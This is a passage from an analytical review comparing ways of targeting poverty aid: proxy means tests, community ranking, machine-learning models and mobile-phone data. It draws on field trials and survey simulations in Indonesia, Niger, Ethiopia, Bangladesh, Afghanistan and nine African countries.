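### Which method people preferred

Indonesian communities were happier with CBT than with the PMT. In PMT neighbourhoods, 57% of the households that Alatas and colleagues interviewed after the payments could name a poor household that should have been on the list, compared with 38% in CBT neighbourhoods. Among neighbourhood heads, 57% thought the PMT was an appropriate method, while 94% approved of CBT. Heads reported about 4.3 complaints per neighbourhood under the PMT and 1.7 under CBT. They were happier with the hybrid than with the PMT, but households were not, and the hybrid was no more accurate than CBT.

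Three to five months into the payments in Niger, 89% of households were satisfied or very satisfied with how recipients were selected, with no significant difference between the three methods. Only non-recipients showed a preference, and they slightly favoured the formulas. Among them, 65% in CBT villages wanted the programme to use the same method again, compared with about 72% in PMT villages and 76% in villages with the food-insecurity formula. Yet non-recipients in PMT villages were 12 percentage points more likely than those in CBT villages to say that somebody who was not poor had been paid.

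People's satisfaction depended far more on whether they had been paid than on the selection method. In Niger, recipients gave an average score of 3.7 on a four-point scale and non-recipients gave 2.9. Surveying mainly recipients will therefore make almost any method look fair.

Premand and Schnitzer suggest that the contrast between the countries arose because manipulation and poor local knowledge affected CBT in Niger but not in Indonesia. Almost half of their respondents thought committee members might try to benefit themselves, and those respondents were more likely to oppose using CBT again. This correlation fits their explanation but does not prove it, because people who were not selected may both distrust the committee and dislike the method.

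The size of the payment may also explain the difference, since $3 gives people little to fight over, while Niger's payments added up to about $480. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) examines a later Indonesian trial in which a place on the list was worth almost $1,000 over six years. Villagers were again more satisfied with CBT than with the PMT, so larger benefits alone did not reverse the preference, at least in Indonesia.

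The number of people involved doesn't explain much either. In Niger, 15 committee members made the choice, while almost half of all households attended Indonesia's open meetings. But Indonesians were just as satisfied when a handful of leaders did the ranking, and their satisfaction didn't depend on how closely the final list matched a PMT's. Alatas and colleagues infer that people were satisfied because they knew local people had decided, though residents of CBT neighbourhoods also wanted fewer changes to the list.

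That would make trust in local decision-makers the important difference, and past experience may shape that trust. Before the trial, Indonesia had chosen recipients for its national cash programme by applying a PMT to lists drawn up with neighbourhood leaders. The World Bank estimated that this programme missed 47% of the poor. People protested over the lists, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. Premand and Schnitzer report no comparable revolt in Niger, which had used a PMT throughout the first phase of its programme. Neither trial tested whether this history mattered, and that would be hard to test with only two countries.

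Evidence from elsewhere in the region suggests that reactions to the same method vary widely. *Targeting in Ultra-Poor Settings* (Schnitzer, Della Guardia and Lake, 2022) describes a programme in Chad that used a careful PMT. In one region, 85% of households reported a conflict in their community in the past year, compared with 40% in another. Some non-recipients in the first region refused to buy from recipients or repay debts to them. In Niger, reports of conflict fell by 22 percentage points after the programme began, under all three methods. Across seven programmes in four countries, the share of non-recipients who thought the selection was fair ranged from 38% for a community-based method in Senegal to 90% for a lottery in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

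### Larger programmes and smaller budgets

Small trials may overstate how well community-based targeting (CBT) works, because it depends on careful facilitators. Sumarto and colleagues also studied CBT in a national programme during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Indonesia let village governments choose recipients from among households that received no other aid. More than 8 million households received about $150 each.

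The researchers measured how quickly the chance of selection falls as consumption rises. Doubling a household's consumption cut its odds of selection by 59% in the original trial, by 68% in the $1,000 trial and by 38% in the national programme. The national figure is lower partly because the poorest families often already received other aid and were therefore ineligible. When the researchers counted every kind of assistance, the fall was 56%.

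In both the later trial and the national programme, villages gave extra weight to widows, the recently ill and families that spent much of their budget on food. They were slightly worse at selecting households with low consumption than a PMT that Sumarto and colleagues simulated with fresh survey data. The government's own PMT data dated largely from 2015, so the simulation was a harder test than a comparison with the PMT the government would have used. The $1,000 trial has a different weakness as evidence for CBT, because residents started with a list generated by the PMT and then added or removed names.

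The Indonesian and Niger trials fixed the number of recipients. Without a quota, community leaders may deal with scarcity by giving less to each household. *Targeting Social Assistance in Fragile Settings* (Abay, Berhane and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which leaders in 180 Ethiopian villages decided both whom to pay and how much. When the researchers halved a village's budget, a household's chance of receiving anything fell by only 8 to 9 percentage points, or about a tenth, while the average payment fell by 43%. The leaders kept exclusion errors low by accepting more inclusion errors and smaller payments. An evaluation that reported only exclusion error would miss the fall in payments.

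The Ethiopian leaders showed more favouritism when the money was real than in a hypothetical exercise, and when the budget was larger. The trial let some leaders choose their own criteria and required others to follow fixed ones. Favouritism was worse under the fixed criteria, perhaps because leaders could use the rules to justify their choices when nobody checked whether they had followed them. *Who gets what?*, a 2026 summary by IFPRI, the research institute that ran the trial, adds that flexible criteria helped leaders reach poorer and conflict-affected households that fixed rules were more likely to miss.

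### How much a better method could change

In Niger's programme villages, 85% of households were poor and the budget covered 43%, so even a perfect ranking would have left out 49% of poor households. Premand and Schnitzer conclude that the differences between methods are small compared with this shortfall. The shortfall is usually worse across the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, where cash programmes typically cover less than 5% of the population and poverty rates are around 40% or higher, according to Schnitzer and colleagues. At those rates, the lowest possible exclusion error is about 87%.

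Households in poor villages are also hard to rank because they live similarly. Schnitzer and colleagues compared 18 PMT and CBT schemes in six countries in the region, all in areas officials had already selected. The typical PMT gave the poorest households 20% more than a lottery would have, and the typical CBT scheme gave them 6% more. *Targeting Social Safety Nets* found little difference between methods on measures of the depth of poverty because the poorest were not much poorer than everyone else. No method was reliably better than a lottery at finding food-insecure households.

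Niger's trial gives an early indication of how much a better-fitted formula might add. Its PMT relied on a national survey from 2011, so Premand and Schnitzer re-estimated the weights with new data from the programme villages, which lowered the inclusion error from 42% to 41%. They then kept the old weights but replaced the answers from the programme's quick registration interviews with answers from their own survey, and the error fell to 36%. The researchers treat this gain as an upper limit, since some of it may reflect real changes in households between the two interviews. Still, more accurate answers would probably have helped the poor in these villages more than better weights.

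## Tests on survey data: does machine learning predict poverty better?

Niger's trial suggested that refitting a formula's weights gains little when the questions stay the same. Researchers can test this in many countries without distributing aid, by using surveys that have already measured households' consumption. They fit a formula to some of the households in a survey and simulate which of the others it would select. They then use the consumption data to count how many poor households the formula would have left out.

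Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use the design on Ethiopia's 2015 living standards survey, in which 4,694 households had complete records. Their formula has 54 typical PMT variables, such as whether the household owns a bed or a bicycle, its head's schooling, and its region. They fit it by lasso regression. To choose the penalty on large weights, they divide the fitting households into three parts and check each candidate penalty on the part left out of the fitting. They repeat everything over 100 random splits and average the results, because a single split might put unusually predictable households in the test set.

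This check matters most for flexible models, because a large enough set of decision trees can reproduce the recorded consumption of every household in the fitting sample, including any recording errors.

### Survey formulas in nine African countries

The usual baseline for newer methods comes from *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018), which tested several kinds of PMT on surveys from nine African countries. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) cites its average errors for a basic PMT as about 37% for inclusion and 72% for exclusion, without giving the poverty line. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle's own summary for the IMF gives an average exclusion error of 80%, counting the poorest 20% of households as poor. The two sets of figures may rest on different poverty lines or different versions of the formula, so neither is much use without that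 detail.

The summary also reports that 40% of non-poor households are counted as poor, which cannot be right as worded. Out of 100 households, the formula would then select 4 of the 20 poor ones and 32 of the 80 others, which is far worse than a lottery. The 40% makes sense if it is the share of selected households that are not poor. The formula then selects only about 7 households in 100, although 20 are poor.

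It selects so few because of the narrow spread of regression predictions that Verme points out. The size of the effect follows from the share of variation that the formula explains, written R²:

spread of predictions = √R² × spread of true consumption

Suppose that log consumption follows a bell curve and that the poorest 20% count as poor. A formula with an R² of 0.48, like those in Indonesia's trial, would predict that about 11% of households are poor, while one with an R² of 0.12 would predict fewer than 1%. Among the poorest fifth in the nine countries, predicted consumption was 50 to 100% higher than actual consumption. The formula missed 55% of the poor in Nigeria and 95% in Ethiopia.

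Brown and colleagues also tried formulas that focus on poor households. Ordinary regression estimates the average consumption of households with a given set of characteristics. Quantile regression can instead estimate a lower level, such as the one that only a fifth of those households fall below. Methods of this kind generally did better, and they don't require machine learning, only a change in what the regression estimates.

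With the same budget, a common form of PMT reduced poverty only slightly more on average than paying everybody the same amount. Equal payments to households chosen by one or two simple facts, such as having young children, did about as well as the PMT, and did better once the researchers allowed for the delays and changes in circumstances that affect a real PMT.

### Ordinary regression against XGBoost

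Yamin ran ordinary regression and XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting, on the same nine countries' surveys and the same basic PMT variables. For each test, Yamin drew 500 households, fitted both models to them, and predicted the consumption of the rest, about 2,200 to 9,900 households depending on the country. Yamin repeated this 500 times per country. People below the 40th percentile of consumption counted as poor, and the models classified people as poor if their predicted consumption fell below that line.

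| Country | R², regression | R², XGBoost | Exclusion error, regression | Exclusion error, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 0.496 | 0.503 | 49% | 61% |
| Ethiopia | 0.119 | 0.136 | 73% | 86% |
| Ghana | 0.389 | 0.392 | 50% | 58% |
| Malawi | 0.401 | 0.373 | 60% | 66% |
| Mali | 0.365 | 0.352 | 67% | 80% |
| Niger | 0.414 | 0.410 | 50% | 62% |
| Nigeria | 0.481 | 0.477 | 39% | 42% |
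| Tanzania | 0.451 | 0.469 | 49% | 57% |
| Uganda | 0.414 | 0.380 | 47% | 56% |

XGBoost explained more of the variation than regression in four countries and less in five, and on average each explained about 39%. XGBoost missed more poor people in every country, with an average exclusion error of 63% against 54% for regression. It classed only about 21% of people as poor and regression about 27%, when 40% were. XGBoost builds its predictions in small steps and stops early to avoid fitting chance patterns, which probably keeps them closer to the average, so fewer fall below the poverty line.

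This difference would hardly affect a programme with a quota, which would pay the lowest-ranked households however high their predictions were. But XGBoost has no advantage under a quota either, because its ranking had a slightly lower Spearman correlation with true consumption in all nine countries, by 0.005 to 0.031.

XGBoost did help when the simulated programme paid each household according to its predicted shortfall from the poverty line. Yamin gave the programme a small budget, 3 to 5% of what it would cost to bring everyone up to the line. When it used the regression predictions without adjustment, the programme made large payments to a few households that looked extremely poor, partly by chance, and reached 7.0% of poor people. With XGBoost's predictions, it reached 11.0%.

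Yamin's proposal reached 12.3% with the ordinary regression. It pulls extreme and imprecise predictions towards more plausible values before the money is divided, so more people receive payments, but the payments are smaller. The same predictions can produce quite different exclusion errors under different payment rules, so a test of a model should include the rule that will be used with it. The face-value rule's bigger payments lifted more people over the poverty line, while the other two rules lifted more out of extreme poverty.

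### Earlier claims of larger gains

Earlier work was more optimistic. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) reports that McBride and Nichols (2018) significantly improved PMT accuracy by combining many randomised models and choosing between them by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests models on households left out of the fitting. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, which builds on work by Noriega-Campero and others, argues that the regressions governments have used for two decades were never designed to predict well for new households and cannot exploit the many nonlinear relationships.

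The first of these problems can be fixed without a flexible model. Statisticians have often built proxy means tests by stepwise regression, which adds or drops one question at a time. *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* points out that this procedure can pick quite different questions from one sample to the next, especially when the answers overlap, as they do in spending surveys. Owning a television and having electricity, for instance, carry much of the same information. A new method may beat a badly built regression because it was tested carefully, and a regression built with the same care could close part of the gap. In Yamin's comparison, both models started from the same fixed list of variables.

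The second complaint is right in principle. Owning no land may be a strong sign of poverty in a village and mean little in a city. A weighted sum gives landlessness the same weight everywhere, while a decision tree can first split households into rural and urban and then treat land differently in each group. The gain depends on how common such patterns are and on having enough households to detect them. Yamin's 500 households may be too few, and when the tests used 1,000, both models directed money better. Tuning also matters. With fixed settings instead of settings chosen by cross-validation, XGBoost did slightly worse than regression even at the task where it had been ahead. The nine-country results therefore don't show that flexible models would fail on a full national survey, but they do show that a government switching from regression to XGBoost shouldn't assume it will miss fewer poor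 people.

### Why the variables set a ceiling

Even a flexible model must give the same prediction to two households whose recorded facts are identical. Suppose two households have a tin roof and no fridge, and consume $1.50 and $3.50 a day. Two others have a cement roof and a fridge, and consume $4.50 and $6.50. The best possible predictions are the group averages, $2.50 and $5.50, so every prediction is wrong by a dollar.

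total variation = variation between groups + variation within groups

3.25 = 2.25 + 1.00

highest possible R² = 2.25 ÷ 3.25 = 0.69

Better software can't reduce the 1.00, because nothing on the form distinguishes the households within each group. An extra question might distinguish them, such as one about illness if the man in the poorest household has been ill all year and his neighbour hasn't.

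Yamin's figures fit this account. The R² of the regression ranges from 0.12 in Ethiopia to 0.50 in Burkina Faso, a gap about eleven times the largest difference between the two models in any one country. Both models do badly in Ethiopia, where the survey's variables contain little information about consumption, and much better in Nigeria.

Gonzales Martinez and Cooray found a larger gain in Indonesia by adding information about households' surroundings. Their survey data had over 1.5 million entries, and they counted the poorest 40% as poor. Because neighbouring districts had similar average spending, they grouped nearby districts, fitted a separate model to each group, and gave the models data from the surrounding area. Exclusion error fell from 28% with standard machine learning to 20%. This is the largest improvement in these survey tests, but exclusion error also falls whenever a model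 classes more households as poor, so a fair comparison needs the inclusion error or the number of households selected. The result suggests that adding data on a household's surroundings improves predictions of its poverty made from its own answers.

### Phone records in four countries

Phone records can also add information. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo, so their results are easier to compare than those of separate studies. They calculated about 2,000 features per person from the phone records and fitted lasso, random forest and gradient boosting models. They then chose the model that performed best on one set of held-out people and reported its accuracy on another.

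The measure is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual values, which is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship and 1 when the fit is perfect. The table shows this correlation for an asset index, which reflects lasting wealth.

| Country | Who was surveyed | People | Correlation with asset index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Rural households in one province | 528 | 0.20 |
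| Malawi | Residents of the five largest cities | 5,469 | 0.42 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | National sample, interviewed by phone | 773 | 0.44 |
| Togo | National sample | 4,345 | 0.59 |

Predictions were weaker for consumption, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.54. The square of a correlation is roughly the share of variation the predictions explain, so even the highest corresponds to about 29%. The PMT used as a benchmark in rural Togo explained about 48%, though on a different sample. Correlations with food security were 0.04 to 0.17, and those with income were practically zero. A phone model will therefore look better when evaluated against wealth than against consumption, and it would be of little use to a programme for people who have just lost their harvest.

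The flexible models had an advantage here, unlike in Yamin's survey tests. Random forests and gradient boosting performed about equally well, and lasso did worse except in some countries when there was very little data. This is plausible because statisticians have spent decades choosing PMT questions with a simple relationship to poverty, while nobody knows in advance how the timing of calls or the number of towers a phone connects to should enter a formula.

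Models using only call and text records were almost as accurate as models using all the phone data. Mobile money, top-ups and internet use each predicted much less on its own. The full models were also clearly more accurate than simply assigning everyone the average wealth of their area in the survey.

Accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed and then more slowly, but it was still rising at 4,500. The World Bank's *Mobile phone data for poverty targeting*, a summary by the same researchers, concludes that a government can start with about 1,000 interviews. That is reasonable for a pilot, but for a programme that will decide who gets money, the continuing gains are a reason to survey more people, particularly where most people live in similar conditions.

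All these correlations describe only phone users. The researchers note that this may do no harm when a programme pays phone owners by mobile money, but could make a programme for the rural poor substantially less effective.

### Accuracy within cities and within villages

The four-country study also tested the models separately among urban and rural people. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the models' correlation with the asset index was 0.44 to 0.60 in the national samples, 0.33 to 0.51 among urban people and 0.32 to 0.37 among rural people. The national correlations were 20 to 70% higher than those within urban or rural areas.

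An invented country of 1,000 households shows how this happens. Half live in cities and half in villages, and 180 of the 210 poor households are rural. Suppose a model can tell only whether a household is rural. With 210 places, it picks village households at random and finds about 76 of the poor households, a recall of 36%. That is better than the 21% expected from a lottery, but it misses all 30 poor urban households. If the programme operates only in villages, the model is no better than a lottery.

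Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) found that poverty maps drawn from satellite images get much of their accuracy from telling cities from countryside, and that their accuracy drops substantially within either one. If a programme uses such a map to choose areas, a poor district of a city may look like the rest of the city. Its residents may then all be ineligible, however accurate the map is for the country as a whole.

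The remedy is to calculate exclusion error separately for each group of poor people who might be missed, using the programme's actual quota and area, so a rural programme needs the rural figure. Where a programme has already limited aid to the poorest districts, as Novissi did, the model can no longer draw on the easily detected differences between richer and poorer districts, and a national correlation exaggerates what it can add. Averages can also hide errors among the very poorest, so Brown and colleagues' finding that consumption is overestimated in the bottom fifth is more informative than an R² for the whole population.

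### What simulated selection leaves out

Survey tests use answers from careful interviews, whereas real programmes often rely on quick registration answers, which probably reduced the accuracy of Niger's PMT more than its old weights did. The held-out households also come from the same survey as the households used to train the model, usually from the same months, so the test doesn't show how well the same formula will work two or three years later, when families have changed. It also assumes that every selected household is found, registered and paid, so it doesn't count people who are excluded because they never hear of the programme or can't prove who they are. The consumption data may contain errors as well, and Gazeaud asked whether these had made even Brown and colleagues' poor results look too good.

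A household survey also does not show who goes without inside the household. In a study of 30 African countries, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle found that about three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children live outside the poorest 20% of households, and about half live outside the poorest 40%. A programme meant to reach malnourished children would therefore miss most of them if it covered only the poorest 20% of households, even if its model ranked every household's consumption perfectly.

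## Field comparisons of phone data, household surveys and community ranking

Survey data can be used to test how well a formula or a phone model predicts consumption, but finding out whom the neighbours would have chosen takes a meeting in each neighbourhood. Aiken and colleagues held those meetings in Bangladesh and also scored the same households with a PMT and with phone records, apparently the first direct comparison of the three methods. An earlier study in Afghanistan compared phone records with two survey measures. Its results were much more favourable to phone data, mainly because it defined the poor differently.

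### How the Bangladesh comparison worked

The study covered three sub-districts of Cox's Bazar, a southern district that hosts many Rohingya refugees. In February and March 2023, interviewers listed about 106,000 households in 201 randomly chosen villages and recorded their phone numbers and a few facts about each home. In March they also held long consumption interviews with 5,006 of these households, spread over 180 neighbourhoods. In the same interviews, they asked the PMT questions and had people rate eight randomly chosen neighbours. The phone companies' records ran from March to July, and the community meetings followed in November.

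The programme paid about $300 each to the 22,000 listed households that the phone model ranked poorest. The accuracy figures come from 100 random splits of the surveyed households, not from checks on the recipients. In each split, the researchers used each method to select the 21% of about 1,250 held-out households that it ranked poorest, then compared the selections with measured consumption.

Scoring the same households with every method avoids the differences between villages that trials have to average out. But the community rankings determined payments of only about $9, so they can't show whether residents would have ranked their neighbours differently if the payments had been $300.

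### Accuracy of each method

The table shows averages over the 100 splits. The scorecard is the ten-question Poverty Probability Index. The peer rating is the average of the private ratings people gave their neighbours and themselves on a five-step scale, from families that "have the least" to those that have the most.

| Method | Recall | Exclusion error | AUC | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
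| PMT | 52% | 48% | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Ten-question scorecard | 42% | 58% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Asset index | 40% | 60% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Phone-based targeting | 32% | 68% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Peer ratings | 31% | 69% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| CBT | 26% | 74% | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Geographic targeting | 24% | 76% | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Lottery | 21% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Phone targeting achieved about a third of the PMT's advantage over a lottery. GiveDirectly summarises the pilot as showing that phone targeting "matched survey-based methods", which is inconsistent with these figures, and concedes in its longer account that the PMT was more accurate. The scorecard also identified 10 percentage points more of the poor than the phone model, although the scorecard's weights came from a national survey of 2016–17 and the researchers had fitted the phone model to local interviews from the same year.

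The PMT result is close to a best case, because it used careful survey answers and kept questions that applicants could easily lie about. Machine learning contributed very little to it. Lasso regression reached 52%, ordinary and stepwise regression 51%, and a random forest, the most flexible of the four, only 48%. Yamin likewise found in nine African countries that a flexible model ranked households no better than regression when both used the same facts.

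Recall varied by 2 or 3 points between splits, and the order of PMT, phone model and CBT was statistically clear. But all 100 splits reuse the same 5,006 households, so this shows that the order doesn't depend on how the researchers divided their sample. It is much weaker evidence that the order would hold in other districts.

The peer ratings depended heavily on people's ratings of themselves. Without these, recall fell from 31% to 28%. When people ranked their eight neighbours instead of rating each on the scale, the neighbours' rankings alone found only 22% of the poor, about as many as random selection would. This may be because a scale lets people report that nearly everyone around them has very little, while a ranking only compares households within one neighbourhood.

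### How much the test penalised community ranking

CBT's recall of 26% needs careful interpretation because parts of the test put it at a disadvantage. Residents ranked only their own neighbourhood, but the main test was to find the poorest 21% of the whole area, so the researchers had to assume that every neighbourhood was equally poor. They repeated the test using the task set at the meetings, which was to find the poorest households within each neighbourhood. CBT's recall stayed at 26%, but the other methods could no longer benefit from knowing which neighbourhoods were poorer. The PMT's recall fell from 52% to 43% and the phone model's fell from 32% to 28%, leaving the phone model with a 2-point lead over CBT that is too small to rely on.

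Timing may also have made the residents' ranking look less accurate. They met eight months after the consumption interviews, so if a family lost its income in between and its neighbours ranked it among the poorest, the test would count their choice as a mistake. The phone records overlapped with the interviews or followed within months.

Residents may also have had something other than consumption in mind, as in Indonesia. To examine this, the researchers replaced consumption with each household's own view of whether it had more or less than others in the village, without refitting the models. Recall fell to 29% for the PMT and 26% for the phone model, and rose only to 27% for CBT. The PMT still ranked households better overall than CBT, with a Spearman correlation of 0.44 against 0.20. Peer ratings had the highest correlation, 0.63, but they include the household's rating of itself, so part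 of that agreement is circular.

Aiken and colleagues conclude that residents' different idea of poverty does not explain CBT's weak performance, and the small rise supports this conclusion. But the PMT has a very large advantage in finding the poorest fifth only when that group is defined by consumption. The phone model's advantage over CBT is less secure, since it nearly disappears within neighbourhoods and reverses slightly when people judge their own poverty.

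### Whom each method selects

Methods with similar error rates can miss quite different people. The researchers estimated how each characteristic changed a household's chance of selection in one test split, holding consumption and the other characteristics constant.

CBT was about 12 percentage points more likely to select a household headed by a widow or widower, and the peer ratings were about 11 points more likely. The PMT and the phone model showed no such preference. The estimates are imprecise because one split contains only 1,252 households, but Indonesian villages also favoured widows. This preference could mean that neighbours know about hardships that a consumption survey misses, or that they think widowed people deserve help regardless of how much they consume.

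The PMT strongly favoured large families. Two extra members, roughly one standard deviation, raised the chance of selection by about 16 percentage points. The invented family of seven has two more members than the survey average, so the PMT would favour it, while the community meetings gave large families no reliable advantage. The PMT also favoured households in poorer neighbourhoods and those without a vehicle, a fridge or much land.

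Phone-based targeting favoured phone owners who made few calls and sent few texts, and households that their neighbours did not know well. Isolation of this kind is hard to see in a list of assets. But individual phone features were only weakly correlated with consumption. The correlation was 0.19 for the most informative feature, the average amount of credit a subscriber added at a time, and lower for others, such as the number of people called.

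Unlike CBT, the PMT and the phone model tended to select households that spent a large share of their budget on food, a common sign of hardship. The researchers found no evidence that residents systematically left out ethnic minorities or isolated families. They also found that phone-based targeting and CBT were both slightly less accurate among minority households, which an average for the whole sample does not show.

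### Households without phone records

The researchers had no phone score for 6% of households. About 2% gave no number or did not consent, and 4% gave a number that did not match any records. All these households ranked last. If they were as poor as the other households, about 6% of poor households had no chance of selection, which would account for about 6 of the 68 percentage points of the phone model's exclusion error. Most of the error would therefore have come from ranking phone users wrongly.

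In this area, the 4% of households without a phone were not poorer than the rest. They consumed an average of $6.49 per person per day, compared with $6.15 for households with a phone. Only about 200 households had no phone, so the difference could be due to chance.

GiveDirectly nonetheless warns that phone ownership in Bangladesh is lowest among women, disabled people and the very poorest. Both findings can be true, because a household can count as owning a phone even if a grandmother living there has none. A few phoneless households can also be extremely poor even when the average phoneless household is not.

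A quarter of households gave several phone numbers. When the researchers replaced the prediction from the most senior member's phone with the average, highest or lowest prediction across the household's phones, recall stayed at 31% or 32%.

### Why combining methods did not help

Because the methods favour different people, combining them could find more of the poor. Aiken and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. In one, they started with the households selected by one method and repeatedly replaced the least poor with the poorest household that only the other method had selected. Adding phone or community choices to the PMT's list in this way never raised recall. Adding peer ratings to the phone model's list raised it by a few points.

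The other way to combine the data was to give one model all the variables. Recall was 52% with the PMT alone, 50% with phone features added, 51% with community rankings added, and 50% with both added. With phone records and community rankings but no PMT, recall was 34%, slightly higher than with phone records alone.

The formula for the best weighted sum of two scores shows what a second source can add:

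share of variation explained = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each score with consumption, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores. The PMT explained 38% of the variation, so r₁ is about 0.62. The phone model's Spearman correlation of 0.23 can stand in for r₂. If the two scores were unrelated, using both would explain about 43%. If their correlation were 0.37, using both would explain 38%, the same as the PMT alone. The phone records would then add no information beyond the PMT's questions, for instance because families that buy more phone credit also own fridges.

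Even in the most favourable of these cases, the phone score could add only about 5 points. Adding the raw features also gives the model more than 1,500 extra variables, with about 3,700 households to train on, so it will pick up some chance patterns. This probably explains why recall fell slightly from 52%.

### Why a small, uniform region is hard

Households in Cox's Bazar were hard to rank because they were relatively alike. The Bangladesh PMT explained 38% of the variation in consumption, compared with 53% for a national PMT in Indonesia and 66% for one in Peru. A PMT can explain a smaller share even if its errors are no larger. For example, if its errors have a variance of 1.0 and consumption has a variance of 3.0 across a country, it explains 67% of the variation. With the same errors in a region where consumption has a variance of only 1.6, it explains 38%.

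The researchers showed the effect by running the test on the poorest 20% of surveyed households and then on larger and larger shares. Every method did badly on the poorest 20% and improved as the sample became more varied.

The Bangladesh results are typical for a quota of 21%. When Aiken and colleagues plotted recall against the quota for PMT and CBT schemes in earlier studies, both of their own results fell close to the trend. However, the gap between PMT and the phone model is larger than in most earlier comparisons. It was narrower in Togo's national sample, where PMT had a recall of 63% and the phone model 50% with a quota of 29%. A model trained on one country's phone records does not work in another, as Aiken and colleagues note, so each country needs its own survey.

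### Afghanistan: imitating a programme's choices

The case for phone data looked stronger in Afghanistan. In 80 of the poorest villages of Balkh province, the government and the World Bank were looking for "ultra-poor" households, to whom they would give a package of livelihood support, cash and training worth about $1,700. Residents first ranked every household by wealth. Officials then visited those in the poorest group and accepted the ones that met at least three of six criteria:

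- the household depended on women's domestic work or on begging;
- it had less than 800 square metres of land, or lived in a cave;
- its main woman was under 50;
- no adult man earned an income;
- school-age children worked for pay;
- it had no productive assets.

About 6% of households qualified. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* tested whether other methods could have found the same households. The researchers collected consumption and asset data in a three-hour survey of 2,814 households, which deliberately included many ultra-poor households. The phone records came from one company with about 30% of the market. Only 535 surveyed households matched these records, and 146 of those were ultra-poor. The researchers trained the phone model to identify ultra-poor households directly from 797 features of phone use. Each method then selected 146 households, or 27%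 of the matched sample. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Ultra-poor found, of 146 | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 | 27% | 0.50 |
| Phone records | 62 | 42% | 0.68 |
| Consumption | 66 | 45% | 0.71 |
| Asset index | 71 | 49% | 0.73 |
| All three combined | 80 | 55% | 0.78 |

*Targeting Development Aid with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2020), a summary of this work, called phone records as accurate as the survey measures. The 2023 article more cautiously calls them "nearly as accurate", but the sample is too small to establish which is more accurate. When the researchers used a single split of the data instead of ten, the phone model had an AUC of 0.75 and the asset index 0.68.

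A quota of 27% is also much higher than the programme's own. To approximate real conditions, the researchers added the households without phones, weighted the sample so that the ultra-poor made up only 5.5%, and set the quota at the same share. Every method then missed most of the people the programme had chosen. Recall fell to 10% for the asset index, 15% for consumption and 11% or 12% for phone records, compared with 5% for a lottery.

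The 11% came from ranking households without phones first. They outnumbered the places available, so the simulated programme chose its recipients from them by lottery and never used the phone model. The 12% came from ranking them last. The AUCs were much further apart, at 0.68 with phoneless households first and 0.51 with them last. AUC covers all quotas, so ranking phoneless households as poorer raised it even though a programme this small could pay only a few of them. In these villages 72% of ultra-poor households owned a phone, compared with 88% of the others, so excluding people without one would have done more harm than in Cox's Bazar.

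When the researchers included every surveyed household, even those on other networks, only about a fifth had phone records. Phone targeting then had an AUC of 0.48 to 0.52, no better than a lottery. The Bangladesh team avoided this problem by obtaining records from all four operators.

### Why the two studies disagree

The asset index had an AUC of 0.73 in both countries, while the phone model scored 0.68 in Afghanistan and 0.61 in Bangladesh. The larger difference between the countries is in the methods the phone model was compared with. Nobody tested a PMT in Afghanistan. Consumption was one of the methods compared there, and it missed 55% of the ultra-poor. In Bangladesh, consumption defined poverty, so a method that measured it perfectly would have had no errors.

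In the Afghan study, the researchers also trained models on the same phone records to predict ordinary measures of poverty. The models explained none of the variation in consumption or in the asset index. Their AUC for identifying households below the national poverty line was between 0.53 and 0.56, little better than chance. If the researchers had used the Bangladesh study's standard, they would have concluded that phone data were almost useless in these villages.

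The phone model must therefore have picked up something about the ultra-poor other than low consumption or few assets. It could not predict the community's wealth ranking either, explaining at most 5% of the variation. It may have detected circumstances listed in the criteria, such as the absence of an earning man, since the features it relied on most included the length of weekend calls and how often the phone stayed at home on weekday nights. The researchers suggest that phone data may capture aspects of well-being that surveys miss. Their comparison of hunger gives this little support, because the ultra-poor households the model found were about as short of food as those it missed.

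The different standard also explains why combining data helped. In the Afghan sample, the asset index and consumption each had a correlation of 0.30 in absolute value with ultra-poor status, and of 0.34 with each other. By the formula above, either one alone explains 9% of the variation in status and the two together explain 13%. Combining two weak scores helps most when they are equally strong and only weakly correlated with each other. The errors of the asset index and the phone model were also nearly unrelated. The phone model missed 57% of the ultra-poor households that the asset index missed, compared with about 55% expected if their errors were unrelated.

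The World Bank's summary of *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* gives a similar explanation: the programme judged several kinds of hardship at once, while consumption and assets each measure one. In Bangladesh, one strong predictor already provided most of the information that the others could provide about a single outcome.

The phone records' contribution to the Afghan gain is less certain. Adding them to assets and consumption together raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.78, an increase no larger than the margin of error. Adding them to assets alone raised it from 0.73 to 0.76. The second comparison matters more in practice, because a programme can record assets cheaply but can rarely measure everyone's consumption.

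### What happens when the programme's list is the truth

Treating a programme's own selections as correct turns exclusion error into the share of chosen households that another method fails to choose, and a household that the programme wrongly rejected counts as correctly left out. Suppose a programme picks 100 families in a village, but only 70 of them are among the 100 neediest. A model that copied the list exactly would have a measured exclusion error of 0% and a true one of 30%, while a model that found all 100 of the neediest would have a measured error of 30%.

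A test that scores a new method by how closely it matches the existing method's choices can't show that the new one is better, because the existing one has a perfect score by definition. It also gives a model a higher score for reproducing the programme's biases. If a village ranking had favoured the village leaders' relatives, and phone records showed who called the leaders, a model could score well by favouring the same people.

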